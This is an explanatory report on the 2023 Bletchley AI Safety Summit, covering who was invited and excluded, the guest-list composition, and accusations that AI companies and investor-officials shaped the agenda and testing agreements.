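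The reviewers did not conclude that AI had caused these changes. Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer uses it. Only about one firm in five used AI or planned to. Many exposed industries are also sensitive to interest rates, which began rising before ChatGPT appeared. Hospitality, which is not very exposed to AI, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. A Danish study found no measurable effect of AI on workers' earnings or hours.

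These figures do not show whether Sunak or the unions were right about jobs in 2023. In the study of adverts, the fall became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release, around the middle of 2023. If AI caused the fall, it was already reducing hiring when delegates met at Bletchley. But Sunak never denied that the labour market would change, and most of the data end in 2025, before the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

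The fall in adverts for well-paid jobs also complicates IFOW's description of AI as a co-pilot for better-off workers. AI might help an experienced programmer while making her employer less willing to hire a junior one.

Work on frontier safety may help the government track these changes. The new unit plans to draw on the AI Security Institute's tests to monitor the length and complexity of tasks AI can complete alone. But neither its review nor its proposed indicators cover how many British workers have software that sets their pace, watches them or recommends their dismissal, the harm that Bell and Pakes stressed in 2023.

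## Who was invited and who was left out

The unions objected to the Bletchley summit's guest list as well as its agenda. These were separate complaints, since ministers could have discussed jobs without inviting any unions. Many charities and rights groups also objected to the guest list, and they joined the unions in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit.

### The open letter

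Three organisations coordinated the letter: the TUC, Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, according to Cantwell-Corn in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Consumers International.

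Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named several British unions among the letter's signatories, including Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists. The International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries, also signed. Those workers may not have read the letter, but union leaders have to answer to their members, which gives them a better claim to speak for other people than most charities have.

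Two signatories had led the advisory groups that ministers closed before the summit. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

The signatories told Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and involved civil society only selectively. They called it a "closed door event" that focused too much on the remote dangers of systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They gave examples of harm that was already happening, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They also said a few large companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. They argued that tackling these problems would lay the foundations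 for managing future risks.

They asked for people with a wide range of expertise, and the communities most exposed to harm, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" in both the summit and the work that followed it. They did not ask Sunak to cancel the summit or stop work on frontier AI, and they did not say how many seats they wanted or who should fill them. The summit was two days away, so the government could hardly have changed the guest list, and the request about later work was more realistic.

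The signatories also wrote their letter without an official guest list. About two weeks before the summit, DSIT had refused to release one, telling Byline Times that this was normal for such events (*Outside the system*, 2023). The list it later published is dated 31 October, the day after the letter. It includes Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which had both signed the letter, so some of the protest came from invited groups.

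### The events outside Bletchley

On the day of the letter, The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, held a "People's Summit for AI Safety" in London. The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023) set out four demands: break up AI monopolies, regulate so that privacy and safety come first, supervise companies aggressively to prevent discrimination, and make online platforms act urgently against AI-generated election disinformation.

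Despite the event's name, the organisers' announcement included quotes from campaigners, an economist, a Nobel laureate and a film-maker who had helped conceive *The Terminator*, but none from a worker or member of the public describing their own experience. The organisers also quoted Marietje Schaake, who wanted governments to listen to more of the people already affected by AI. Two days later, she chaired the roundtable on frontier AI and society at Bletchley.

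The AI Fringe was friendlier to the government. It held public events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, intended to complement the summit and give a platform to groups often left out of such discussions. Its 24 partners ranged from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work to Google DeepMind, Barclays and Accenture, but included no unions.

That week, a small group of citizens tried to do what the open letter had asked for. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a plan for the Sortition Foundation to randomly select a representative group of 12 members of the public. Eleven took part. Over four days they attended Fringe sessions at the British Library, questioned experts, tried AI tools and discussed what they had learned, helped by professional facilitators.

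Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, listed their seven recommendations:

- A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south.
- A British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, informed by roundtables of experts.
- A campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes and workplaces.
- Training for people whose work changes, perhaps paid for by a levy on employers.
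- A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being.
- A shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
- Openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators could open when an AI system goes wrong.

The panel also reviewed the week's events. Its members had wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists and the current harms of social media, but also about practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration had recognised the importance of safety. If these 11 people were at all typical, involving the public would still have left catastrophic risk on the agenda alongside present harms.

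The panel was a quick, cheap experiment, and its members knew little about AI on the Monday. But the panel was small, and all its members came from England. Connected by Data, which organised the panel, had also helped coordinate the open letter. It wanted the public to have more power over AI, and by the end the panel did too, though the organisers reported that members disagreed on some points.

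### Clifford's case for a small summit

In early October, Matt Clifford explained on X why numbers were limited. He wrote that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting, which meant "making very tough decisions about invitations" (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023)). Around 100 people would attend, split roughly between ministers, company chief executives, academics and international civil society. The companies would be those building the most powerful models, because the summit was about frontier risk.

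Clifford denied that this would help large companies keep out competitors. He told his followers that firms with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny and that others should be free to innovate. But Ryan Carrier, who ran the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the summit risked becoming an undemocratic meeting with industry, and that governments and corporations did not know enough to recognise all the harms.

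A meeting limited to a hundred people allows real discussion in groups, and ministers may speak more frankly without an audience. But the limit doesn't settle who should be invited, which depends on what a wider guest list is meant to achieve.

### Rights, knowledge and consent

Critics gave three reasons for inviting more people, which they usually didn't distinguish. Affected people may have a right to be heard, they may know things that experts don't, and their consent may make a policy legitimate.

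A right to be heard is hard to apply to a summit about extinction, since extinction would affect everybody. At a meeting of 100 people, everybody can be heard only through representatives, and ministers could reply that elected governments already represented their citizens. The summit also made no binding rules. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was a communiqué, which created no formal obligations. Leaving out the unions would have been much harder to defend if ministers had been drafting a law on dismissal by algorithm.

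The reply about elected governments would also justify leaving companies out, though, because governments represent companies as well. The organisers invited companies separately because only the developers could tell governments about unreleased models and agree to have them tested. This is a good reason to invite developers, but not to invite a company that builds no such models.

The case for inviting people because of what they know depends on the subject. A postal worker probably can't help judge whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses. But the roundtable on society concluded that testers should measure a model's effects where people use it, and someone who had worked under an algorithmic manager would have had relevant experience. Five such people would have taken up 5% of the places and left the summit small and mostly technical.

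Neither a union leader nor 11 randomly chosen citizens could consent on behalf of a whole country by attending the summit for a day. But consent matters much less for a single meeting than it would if governments turned the summit's ideas into lasting policy, for example by deciding which models the public may use or ordering the pause in development that one roundtable considered. Ministers did claim some popular backing for the declaration, telling the UK Parliament that the 28 governments that signed it represented most of the world's population, though several of those governments do not hold free elections.

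The case for giving unions seats at the Bletchley summit rests mainly on their knowledge, and it supports a handful of places. Arguments from rights and consent better support a permanent role for unions in the policy that followed, which the open letter also requested.

### The 24 preparatory events

DSIT argued that it had given people the chance to share what they knew without attending the summit. The UK government's summary of its preparations describes 24 events, most of which ministers attended. Officials worked with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the British Standards Institution and Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. They also held roundtables with businesses, investors and think tanks. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, and others sent questions online.

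These discussions covered much of what the letter's signatories cared about. Participants raised bias, disinformation, online harm and the effect of AI on jobs, especially in the creative industries. Some said engaging citizens was central to understanding how AI affects society. Participants also broadly agreed with the summit's focus on frontier risks, according to the officials who wrote the summary.

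None of the six partner bodies represented workers, and the summary lists no union among the participants. Officials said participants' views had helped to shape the summit, but the summary doesn't link particular comments to decisions about it. The best possible example is a call for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk, which the governments at Bletchley agreed to commission, though officials may have wanted such a report anyway.

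DSIT published this account on 31 October, after it had set the summit's programme. People who attended the early events might have influenced the programme, but it was too late for critics who read the account to do so. The 24 events were a reasonable way to gather information, but they gave workers and affected communities no evident say in choosing the summit's subject.

### Counting the guest list

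In February 2024, Baroness Harding asked Michelle Donelan how she was guarding against excessive influence by large technology companies. Donelan told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that a third of those represented at the summit came from civil society, roughly a third from countries and a third from companies. She added that some of the companies had only three employees.

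The UK government's list of confirmed attendees provides a check. It names 120 organisations besides the British hosts: 46 under "academia and civil society", 40 from industry, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations, such as the United Nations. The shares are as follows:

- Academia and civil society: 46 ÷ 120 = 38%.
- Industry: 40 ÷ 120 = 33%.
- Governments and multilateral organisations: (27 + 7) ÷ 120 = 28%.

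Donelan's figures are therefore close, if "civil society" means everything under the first heading, including universities. The next table splits that heading into smaller groups and shows where the organisations were based. It counts Türkiye as part of Europe, and REAL ML as Indian because its delegate, Vidushi Marda, was from Bangalore.

| Type of organisation | Number on the list | Based outside the US, UK and Europe |
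|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research centres | 17 | 3 |
| Academies, research institutes and public research bodies | 9 | 3 |
| Think tanks, charities, funders and campaign groups | 18 | 2 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0 |
| Intergovernmental human rights body | 1 | 1 |
| Research arm of an AI company | 1 | 1 |
| Industry | 40 | 7 |
| Governments | 27 | 17 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 0 |
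| Total | 120 | 34 |

The first heading covers 46 organisations, including 17 universities. Without the universities, 29 remain, or 24% of the list. Another 11 were not civil society in the usual sense, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state funder that Clifford chaired. That leaves 18 organisations, or 15% of the list, less than half the share Donelan gave.

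Some of these classifications are debatable. The industry section includes EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the philanthropic Omidyar Group. Moving both to civil society would raise its total to 20 organisations, or 17%. But many of the 18 already counted as civil society were think tanks, such as Brookings and RAND. Only about six, or 5% of the list, worked mainly on people's rights or present harms: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and REAL ML.

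Unions were absent. The TUC, whose member unions represent 5.5 million workers, had no place, although techUK, which represents technology companies, did. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International were also missing.

Clifford's focus on frontier AI does not fully explain this, because the organisers applied it loosely when inviting companies. The nine developers that signed the testing agreement account for ten of the 40 industry entries, since Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately. Some of the other 30 had an obvious reason to attend, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. But the list also included Sony, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and the defence startup Helsing, so there was probably room for a union.

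Small firms were not well represented either. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, of which 18 were large, established firms. The other 16 were startups and growing companies, but tended to be older and larger ones. This is consistent with Donelan's remark about firms with three employees, but suggests that such firms were unusual.

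Of the 27 governments on the guest list, 17 (63%) came from outside the United States and Europe, compared with 10 of the 46 academic and civil society organisations (22%) and 7 of the 40 industry organisations (18%). Those ten academic and civil society organisations included three from Canada, one from Africa (the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) and one from Latin America (the National University of Córdoba in Argentina).

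The list records organisations, so a government that sent four delegates counts the same as a charity that sent one. Donelan may have been counting people instead. In January 2024 the UK government promised to publish a more detailed list of attendees in due course.

Emran Mian also relied on the published guest list when Dawn Butler told him in November 2023 that some organisations had felt left out. He replied that the reporting was "probably slightly overdone". The list supports his claim that the civil society guests did not all belong to one camp, since it includes both the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for AI Safety. It does not rebut the unions' criticism, because they were not on it.

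### What a place in the room was worth

People who attended did not necessarily have influence. Marda told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". She also asked why the civil society participants in a supposedly global conversation came mostly from the United States and Britain.

The order of events supports her first complaint. The UK government announced the Bletchley Declaration at the start of the first day, so nothing delegates said at the roundtables could have changed it. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reported that the press could not attend the roundtables, so outsiders had to rely on the chairs' accounts.

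The second day had its own guest list and two meetings. Sunak chaired one on security, for the nine developers and countries that Clifford called "like-minded". It produced the agreement to test new models. Donelan chaired the other, where ministers from all 28 countries agreed to the scientific report on AI risk. Clifford's account of these meetings mentioned no role for charities, unions or campaign groups. Most civil society delegates therefore seem to have attended only the first day's discussions, while the main agreements were made before or after them.

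There were good reasons for some of this secrecy. Governments could not easily discuss how to test for biological weapons in front of campaigners, or with every country present, and diplomats normally settle a declaration before leaders arrive. But the secrecy undermines Donelan's use of attendance figures as a safeguard, because a third of the guests cannot balance the companies' influence if they are absent when the companies make their agreement.

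Civil society delegates used their access to criticise the summit. On 1 November, 12 organisations and individuals signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They urged governments to enforce existing laws, require independent tests and give regulators the power to impose sanctions. They also warned that their views were those of "a limited few" and could not stand in for those of the communities AI affected. The signatories included Schaake and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks.

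Some of the critics' concerns also came up at the summit itself. Clifford told MPs that delegates had often asked where the global south fitted in if a few companies in America, Britain and China built all the most powerful models. He listed this among the big unanswered questions.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Several people at Bletchley wanted later summits to be more open. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that she would like more involvement from unions and other communities. The People's Panel asked whether the public could help set the agenda.

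The next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, barely changed who took part. Leaders met by video link, and ministers met in Seoul the following day. Their declaration named inclusivity as a goal alongside safety and innovation, but the best-known result was another set of voluntary safety promises from 16 companies.

France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, answered much of the complaint about Bletchley's guest list. It brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, with union leaders and charities taking part alongside companies and heads of government. Work and the public interest were prominent on the programme. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government thought the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and contained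 too little on national security.

India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was larger still, with a public exhibition and many more participants from developing countries. It did the most to address Marda's objection that a global conversation should not consist mostly of Americans and Britons. But governments still negotiated the declaration, and visitors to the exhibition had no more say over it than the public had at Bletchley.

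The later summits also lend some support to Clifford's case for a small summit. Bletchley produced a specific agreement on testing, while safety was a much smaller part of the Paris programme. But the Paris hosts chose to change the focus, and a summit could include a few union representatives without inviting 1,000 people.

Larger summits do not appear to have made the British public feel they have much influence over UK AI policy. In a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 60% of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* cites that result alongside a proposal for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, similar to the standing role the People's Panel requested in 2023.

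## The charge that AI companies shaped the agenda

Many of the people who objected to the Bletchley guest list also distrusted the companies on it. Some complained that ministers had listened too much to the developers whose models they wanted to test. Others went further and accused the largest developers of stirring up fear of extinction for commercial gain. Both groups warned of regulatory capture, in which public rules or bodies serve the industry they are meant to oversee.

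### Lobbying, dependence and capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. A company may gain or lose a fortune from a rule that costs each member of the public very little. Companies therefore put much more effort than the public into influencing rules, and over time regulation drifts towards what they want. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than their regulators.

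*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. A bad law that officials wrote without any help from companies would not qualify, and neither would a good law that a company persuaded ministers to adopt.

Suppose ministers are deciding whether the makers of powerful AI models should need a licence. A company that asks for licences is lobbying. If officials cannot test the models themselves and must accept the company's results, they depend on it for information. If the government's own scientists test the models and also conclude that licences are necessary, they simply agree with the company. Capture occurs if the company's influence leads to a licence that benefits it at the public's expense, for example one with a fee that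 no smaller rival can pay.

These cases look much the same from outside, because in all of them ministers do what a company wanted. In 2023 the evidence of influence was fairly strong. Sunak met the heads of the three leading laboratories just before the extinction statement came out, and his government used the companies' term "frontier" AI. Wei and colleagues call such influence agenda-setting. Of the 17 experts they interviewed about American AI policy, 15 said companies used it.

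There was also evidence of honest agreement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the same statement, and neither ran an AI company. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Ministers could have reached their view by listening to scientists like these. The evidence of influence also does not show whether the policy harmed the public, which is the other half of the definition.

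### Two ways to profit from fear

Critics described two ways in which companies might benefit from talk of extinction.

A focus on existential risk could help large AI companies by keeping out competitors. If governments fear a catastrophe, they may demand expensive safety checks from every developer. A test that costs £5 million adds 0.5% to the budget of a company spending £1 billion on a model, but 50% to the budget of one spending £10 million. Developers of open models also cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it, so a rule that made developers responsible for misuse might stop them from releasing such models.

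A focus on existential risk can also benefit AI companies by delaying regulation of their existing products. While officials prepare for dangers that may be years away, companies can go on selling those products without new rules on bias, privacy or copyright.

If companies were using fear of AI to keep out competitors, the likely result would be strict laws that small developers struggled to meet, whereas using it to delay regulation would lead to voluntary promises and few laws. A company might want both, so that future rivals needed licences while its current products stayed unregulated. But critics cannot cite the absence of an AI law as proof that companies used the law to shut out competitors.

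Britain introduced neither licences nor compulsory tests for AI models, so the first theory does not explain what happened there, although companies may have hoped for such rules and not got them. The delay theory fits the outcome better. It also matches the main worry of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, that capture would lead to weak or lopsided regulation, or none. But the government had decided against an AI law before extinction became a political subject, so companies did not need to raise fears of extinction to prevent one.

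### LeCun and Ng accuse their rivals

The best-known accusations came in the days around the summit. Yann LeCun of Meta wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were doing "massive corporate lobbying". He said they were trying to bring about "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", Futurism reported. He thought the greater danger was that a few companies would control AI. Bloomberg reported on 1 November that Hassabis had called Meta's criticisms preposterous.

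Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar accusation in the Australian Financial Review. He said some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). He thought lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

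LeCun and Ng both described an attempt to keep out competitors. That motive is plausible, but it does not show that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei disbelieved their own warnings. Nor did everyone in the industry with that motive emphasise extinction. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and stood to gain from any barrier to its competitors, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed talk of extinction in an interview with WIRED in June 2023. The loudest warnings came from the heads of three specialist laboratories, one of which belonged to Google.

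The accusers had commercial interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models and would have suffered from limits on open release. Ng had founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, co-founded Coursera and been chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) noted. Andreessen Horowitz, which warned the House of Lords about a "government-protected cartel", is an American venture capital firm that backs AI startups. The Associated Press reported in The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) that technology leaders on both sides were lobbying for rules that would suit them.

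These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims, but they do not make the claims false, and the same goes for Altman's warnings about extinction. Neil Lawrence had less to gain from making the accusation. He held a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, yet he told a House of Lords committee in September 2023 that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he thought the big technology companies wanted closed systems because they were dominant and did not want to be disrupted. He also said that the risk of criminals and hostile groups using open models was a serious concern, though LeCun and Ng had played it down.

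### Kak's warning on the second day

Amba Kak, one of the few civil society delegates present on the summit's second day, made a different case to ministers and company executives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she responded to an assumption she had heard throughout the summit, that larger models would always be more capable. Larger models need more chips, computing power and data. Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, and the big technology companies controlled much of the best data. She argued that if governments treated ever larger models as inevitable, they would strengthen the companies that owned these resources.

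Kak thought this concentration of power was bad for innovation, national security and democracy. It also created single points of failure. If most banks relied on the same model or cloud provider, one fault could affect them all. She said people who represented the public should lead the discussion, because the companies had "direct conflicts of interest in the outcome".

Her argument does not depend on anyone having lied about extinction, since an executive might sincerely fear a catastrophe and still recommend remedies that leave his own company in charge. She wanted more regulation, whereas LeCun and Ng feared too much. She welcomed the idea of independent tests before release but said the companies' voluntary agreement would remain "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national law. She wanted enforceable consequences for companies whose models failed, and asked whether the testers would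 have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent.

Kak showed that a few companies had great power over the technology. It is harder to establish whether they used that power to set the British government's priorities. Critics who believed they did could point to the two technology investors Sunak put in charge of the taskforce and the summit.

### Ian Hogarth's shares

Hogarth had made many investments in AI companies before he became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. Two days before the summit, Byline Times asked whether the government was channelling public money towards private benefit. It also asked about the interests of other taskforce members.

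When DSIT announced that Hogarth would sell his conflicting holdings, it did not name the companies or set a deadline. Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, wrote to the department for details in September. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, replied on 19 October that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings and signed a statement with him about how to manage each one. Munby (2023) would not publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered to meet Stowell. She also wrote that the department was still "putting in place" the measures, four months after Hogarth had started.

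The public had to wait another year for a list. DSIT first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) on 18 October 2024, 16 months after his appointment. The version of February 2025 names four companies whose work fell directly within the taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic, which builds frontier models.
- Stability AI, which builds models and makes many of them openly available.
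- Conjecture, a London startup that works on AI safety.
- Lakera, which makes security tools for AI systems.

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, though officials had not required it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from decisions he made in office.

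He remained a partner at the venture fund Plural while working in government, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about investments within the institute's scope. He also agreed not to take part in government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest, or to share confidential information with his outside businesses.

The four holdings did not give him a clear financial interest in any single policy. Strict rules might have helped Anthropic by keeping out competitors, but they could have hurt Stability AI, whose head of public policy was urging peers to protect open innovation. Conjecture and Lakera had the clearest interest in the government's turn to safety, because fear of dangerous models creates customers for companies that make models safer. The sales and the ban on taking part in purchases dealt with that conflict, but for more than a year outsiders could not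 verify this.

Hogarth had also published views that would have been awkward for an investor hoping to enrich Anthropic. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he wrote an essay for the Financial Times that called on the world to "slow down the race to God-like AI", by which he meant systems much more capable than people. He suggested that governments outlaw attempts to build such systems outside a highly secure facility. This ban would have stopped Anthropic from pursuing the most valuable version of its product.

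Hogarth also complained in the essay that safety research received too little investment, and The Record pointed out that he had put money into it himself. People often invest in what they believe in, and the essay shows that he held his views before he had any public money to spend, though a sceptic could read the complaint as a way to promote his own holdings. When peers asked him about conflicts of interest that September, he told them he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions".

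### Matt Clifford's investments

Clifford's case is harder to judge. He represented Sunak from 1 August to 2 November 2023, while still running Entrepreneur First. When Dawn Butler asked why he was not joining the AI Safety Institute after the summit, he told MPs he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders".

*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and updated in February 2025, lists direct holdings in about 40 companies. None is a developer that signed the Bletchley testing agreement. One is the defence company Helsing, which had a place at the summit. Clifford, one of the summit's two organisers, also had money in a fund run by Plural, the taskforce chair's firm. The list does not date each investment, so it does not show exactly what he held in 2023.

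When Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, he agreed to DSIT's conditions that he make no new AI investments, take no part in public purchasing decisions, and try to sell his shares in Faculty for no more than their value when he signed the agreement. He has since sold them. The published document describes no comparable conditions for the summit. Officials may have agreed some privately, since DSIT has said that he declared all relevant conflicts to its permanent secretary. In October 2024 it released only part of the information requested about his interests (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024)).

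Clifford backed startups, so he had little to gain from rules that protected the largest laboratories. Most startups cannot afford to train a frontier model and instead build products on another company's. They benefit if the government leaves small firms alone and makes the big developers responsible for safety, as he recommended.

### Clifford's defence of the testing agreement

On 8 November 2023 Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether safety checks might become so costly that only big developers could afford them. He called this "a huge risk". He said small firms did not build their own models, so the government had applied its checks to the companies that did. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some criticisms of the relationship between governments and large companies were reasonable, but rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He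 said that anyone "building something unusually powerful" should face "unusual scrutiny", and that small firms did not have to hand over their models.

The list of companies mostly supports his claim. Seven of the nine had already made safety promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers added Elon Musk's AI company and Mistral, a new French developer chosen partly for its work on open models. Inflection and Mistral had few staff, but both had raised large sums.

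The testers asked for limited access to each model, in the form that the public would receive. They did not ask for its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. They also obtained what Clifford called logging-free access, which meant that developers would not use the testers' questions in future models. This mattered because a question about a biological weapon might itself contain dangerous information.

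But the companies could still, in Clifford's words, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". This is strong evidence against LeCun and Ng's accusation, at least for Britain, because an agreement that a company can leave at any time, and that no other company has to join, cannot keep rivals out of the market. It also weakens Clifford's claim about scrutiny because, as Kak objected, a company that can choose whether to face a test may refuse one it expects to fail.

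### Did the companies keep their word?

The three laboratories that Sunak named in June 2023 did not immediately provide the access they had promised. Five months later, Clifford told MPs that officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements, which had to protect commercial secrets as well as national security. In April 2024 Politico reported that the institute had still been unable to test most leading models before release. Google DeepMind's were the main exception.

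Cooperation improved after that. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and later that year British and American government testers examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. But in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and TIME reported that Google had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. Google said it was honouring its public commitments.

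In 2026 the institute was still testing leading models, in some respects with better access than Clifford had requested. For example, it could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI had little commercial reason to help the government demonstrate that its products could break into a well-defended network. This counts against the most cynical form of the delay theory, in which companies offered tests only for show.

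The companies partly kept their promises, some better than others. The institute publishes results for particular models, but outsiders have no full record of what it asked for or which companies refused. They also cannot tell how often it saw a model early enough to affect its release. Britain still has no law requiring companies to give the institute early access.

By then several of the companies were asking for firmer rules, mainly in the United States. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become binding. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had organised a letter supporting open models. Google and OpenAI backed Huang's letter, so the companies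 did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of open models.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, technical staff and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The danger LeCun and Ng described is therefore more realistic for a compulsory American system than it was for Sunak's voluntary one. Whether such a system amounted to capture would depend on details such as who set the tests and whether low-risk models were exempt.

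### The Lords ask for safeguards

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered the charge in its February 2024 report on large language models and concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". Besides lobbying, the committee worried that officials who lacked technical knowledge might come to rely on a small group of private experts, or that a single way of thinking might take hold because nobody challenged it. Either could lead to rules that favoured a few companies without anyone intending it.

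The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not find that capture had already happened. After questioning Hogarth in public and Munby in private, the peers were reassured that the government took conflicts of interest seriously. They wrote that there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But they thought secrecy about his arrangements could damage confidence in the government's work. They wanted the government to keep bringing in outside experts, with stronger protections.

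They recommended several:

- Ministers should make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and measure how new policies and standards affect it.
- Officials should have people inside and outside government challenge their plans, a practice known as red teaming.
- Officials should receive more technical training, and the government should consult the public on proposed technical standards.
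- People appointed to prominent AI roles should reveal in general terms how they are managing their conflicts, and should confirm within six months that the arrangements are complete.

Under the last of these proposals, Hogarth would have made a public statement by December 2023, ten months before DSIT published anything about his individual interests. The other proposals addressed a problem that selling shares cannot solve, since an official with no investments can still adopt a company's view of which risks matter if he hears no other view.

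Ministers offered much less. When the committee asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, what his department was doing about capture, he spoke of removing barriers for smaller companies and suggested no new safeguards. Donelan pointed to the mix of organisations on the summit's guest list. In the government's formal response of April 2024, Donelan (2024) relied on competition law and a new bill to strengthen the competition regulator. She wrote that recruits to the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department would then manage. She did not commit the government to red teaming or the six-month deadline.

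In the letter accompanying the response, she also cited praise from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence that the policy was working. Their praise was relevant to the government's aim of attracting AI companies to Britain, but it was weak evidence that the government was supervising them well, because companies have good reason to praise a supervisor that asks little of them.

Stowell replied on 2 May 2024. She welcomed the government's promise to avoid harming open-source developers but was "disappointed" that it had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against capture. Stowell (2024) wrote that these safeguards had to go "beyond declaring interests" and that even an unfounded impression of closeness between technology leaders and the people making AI policy could do lasting damage to public trust.

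Donelan (2024) answered in a letter two weeks later that the government had reduced its reliance on outsiders by hiring its own experts, without losing its impartiality. She added that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide the rules, and that ministers would consider the effect on competition before passing any law.

Having its own experts let the government check what developers told it, as Hogarth had argued. But Donelan acknowledged that many of the new experts came from leading AI companies. They might bring their former employers' assumptions or hope to return to those companies. Red teaming would have been an easy precaution against this, but Donelan declined to promise it and gave no reason.

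### Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic

In October 2025, 15 months after he lost office, Sunak became a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. Both companies had signed the testing agreement he announced at Bletchley. While he was prime minister, Microsoft had also promised to spend £2.5 billion on British AI infrastructure.

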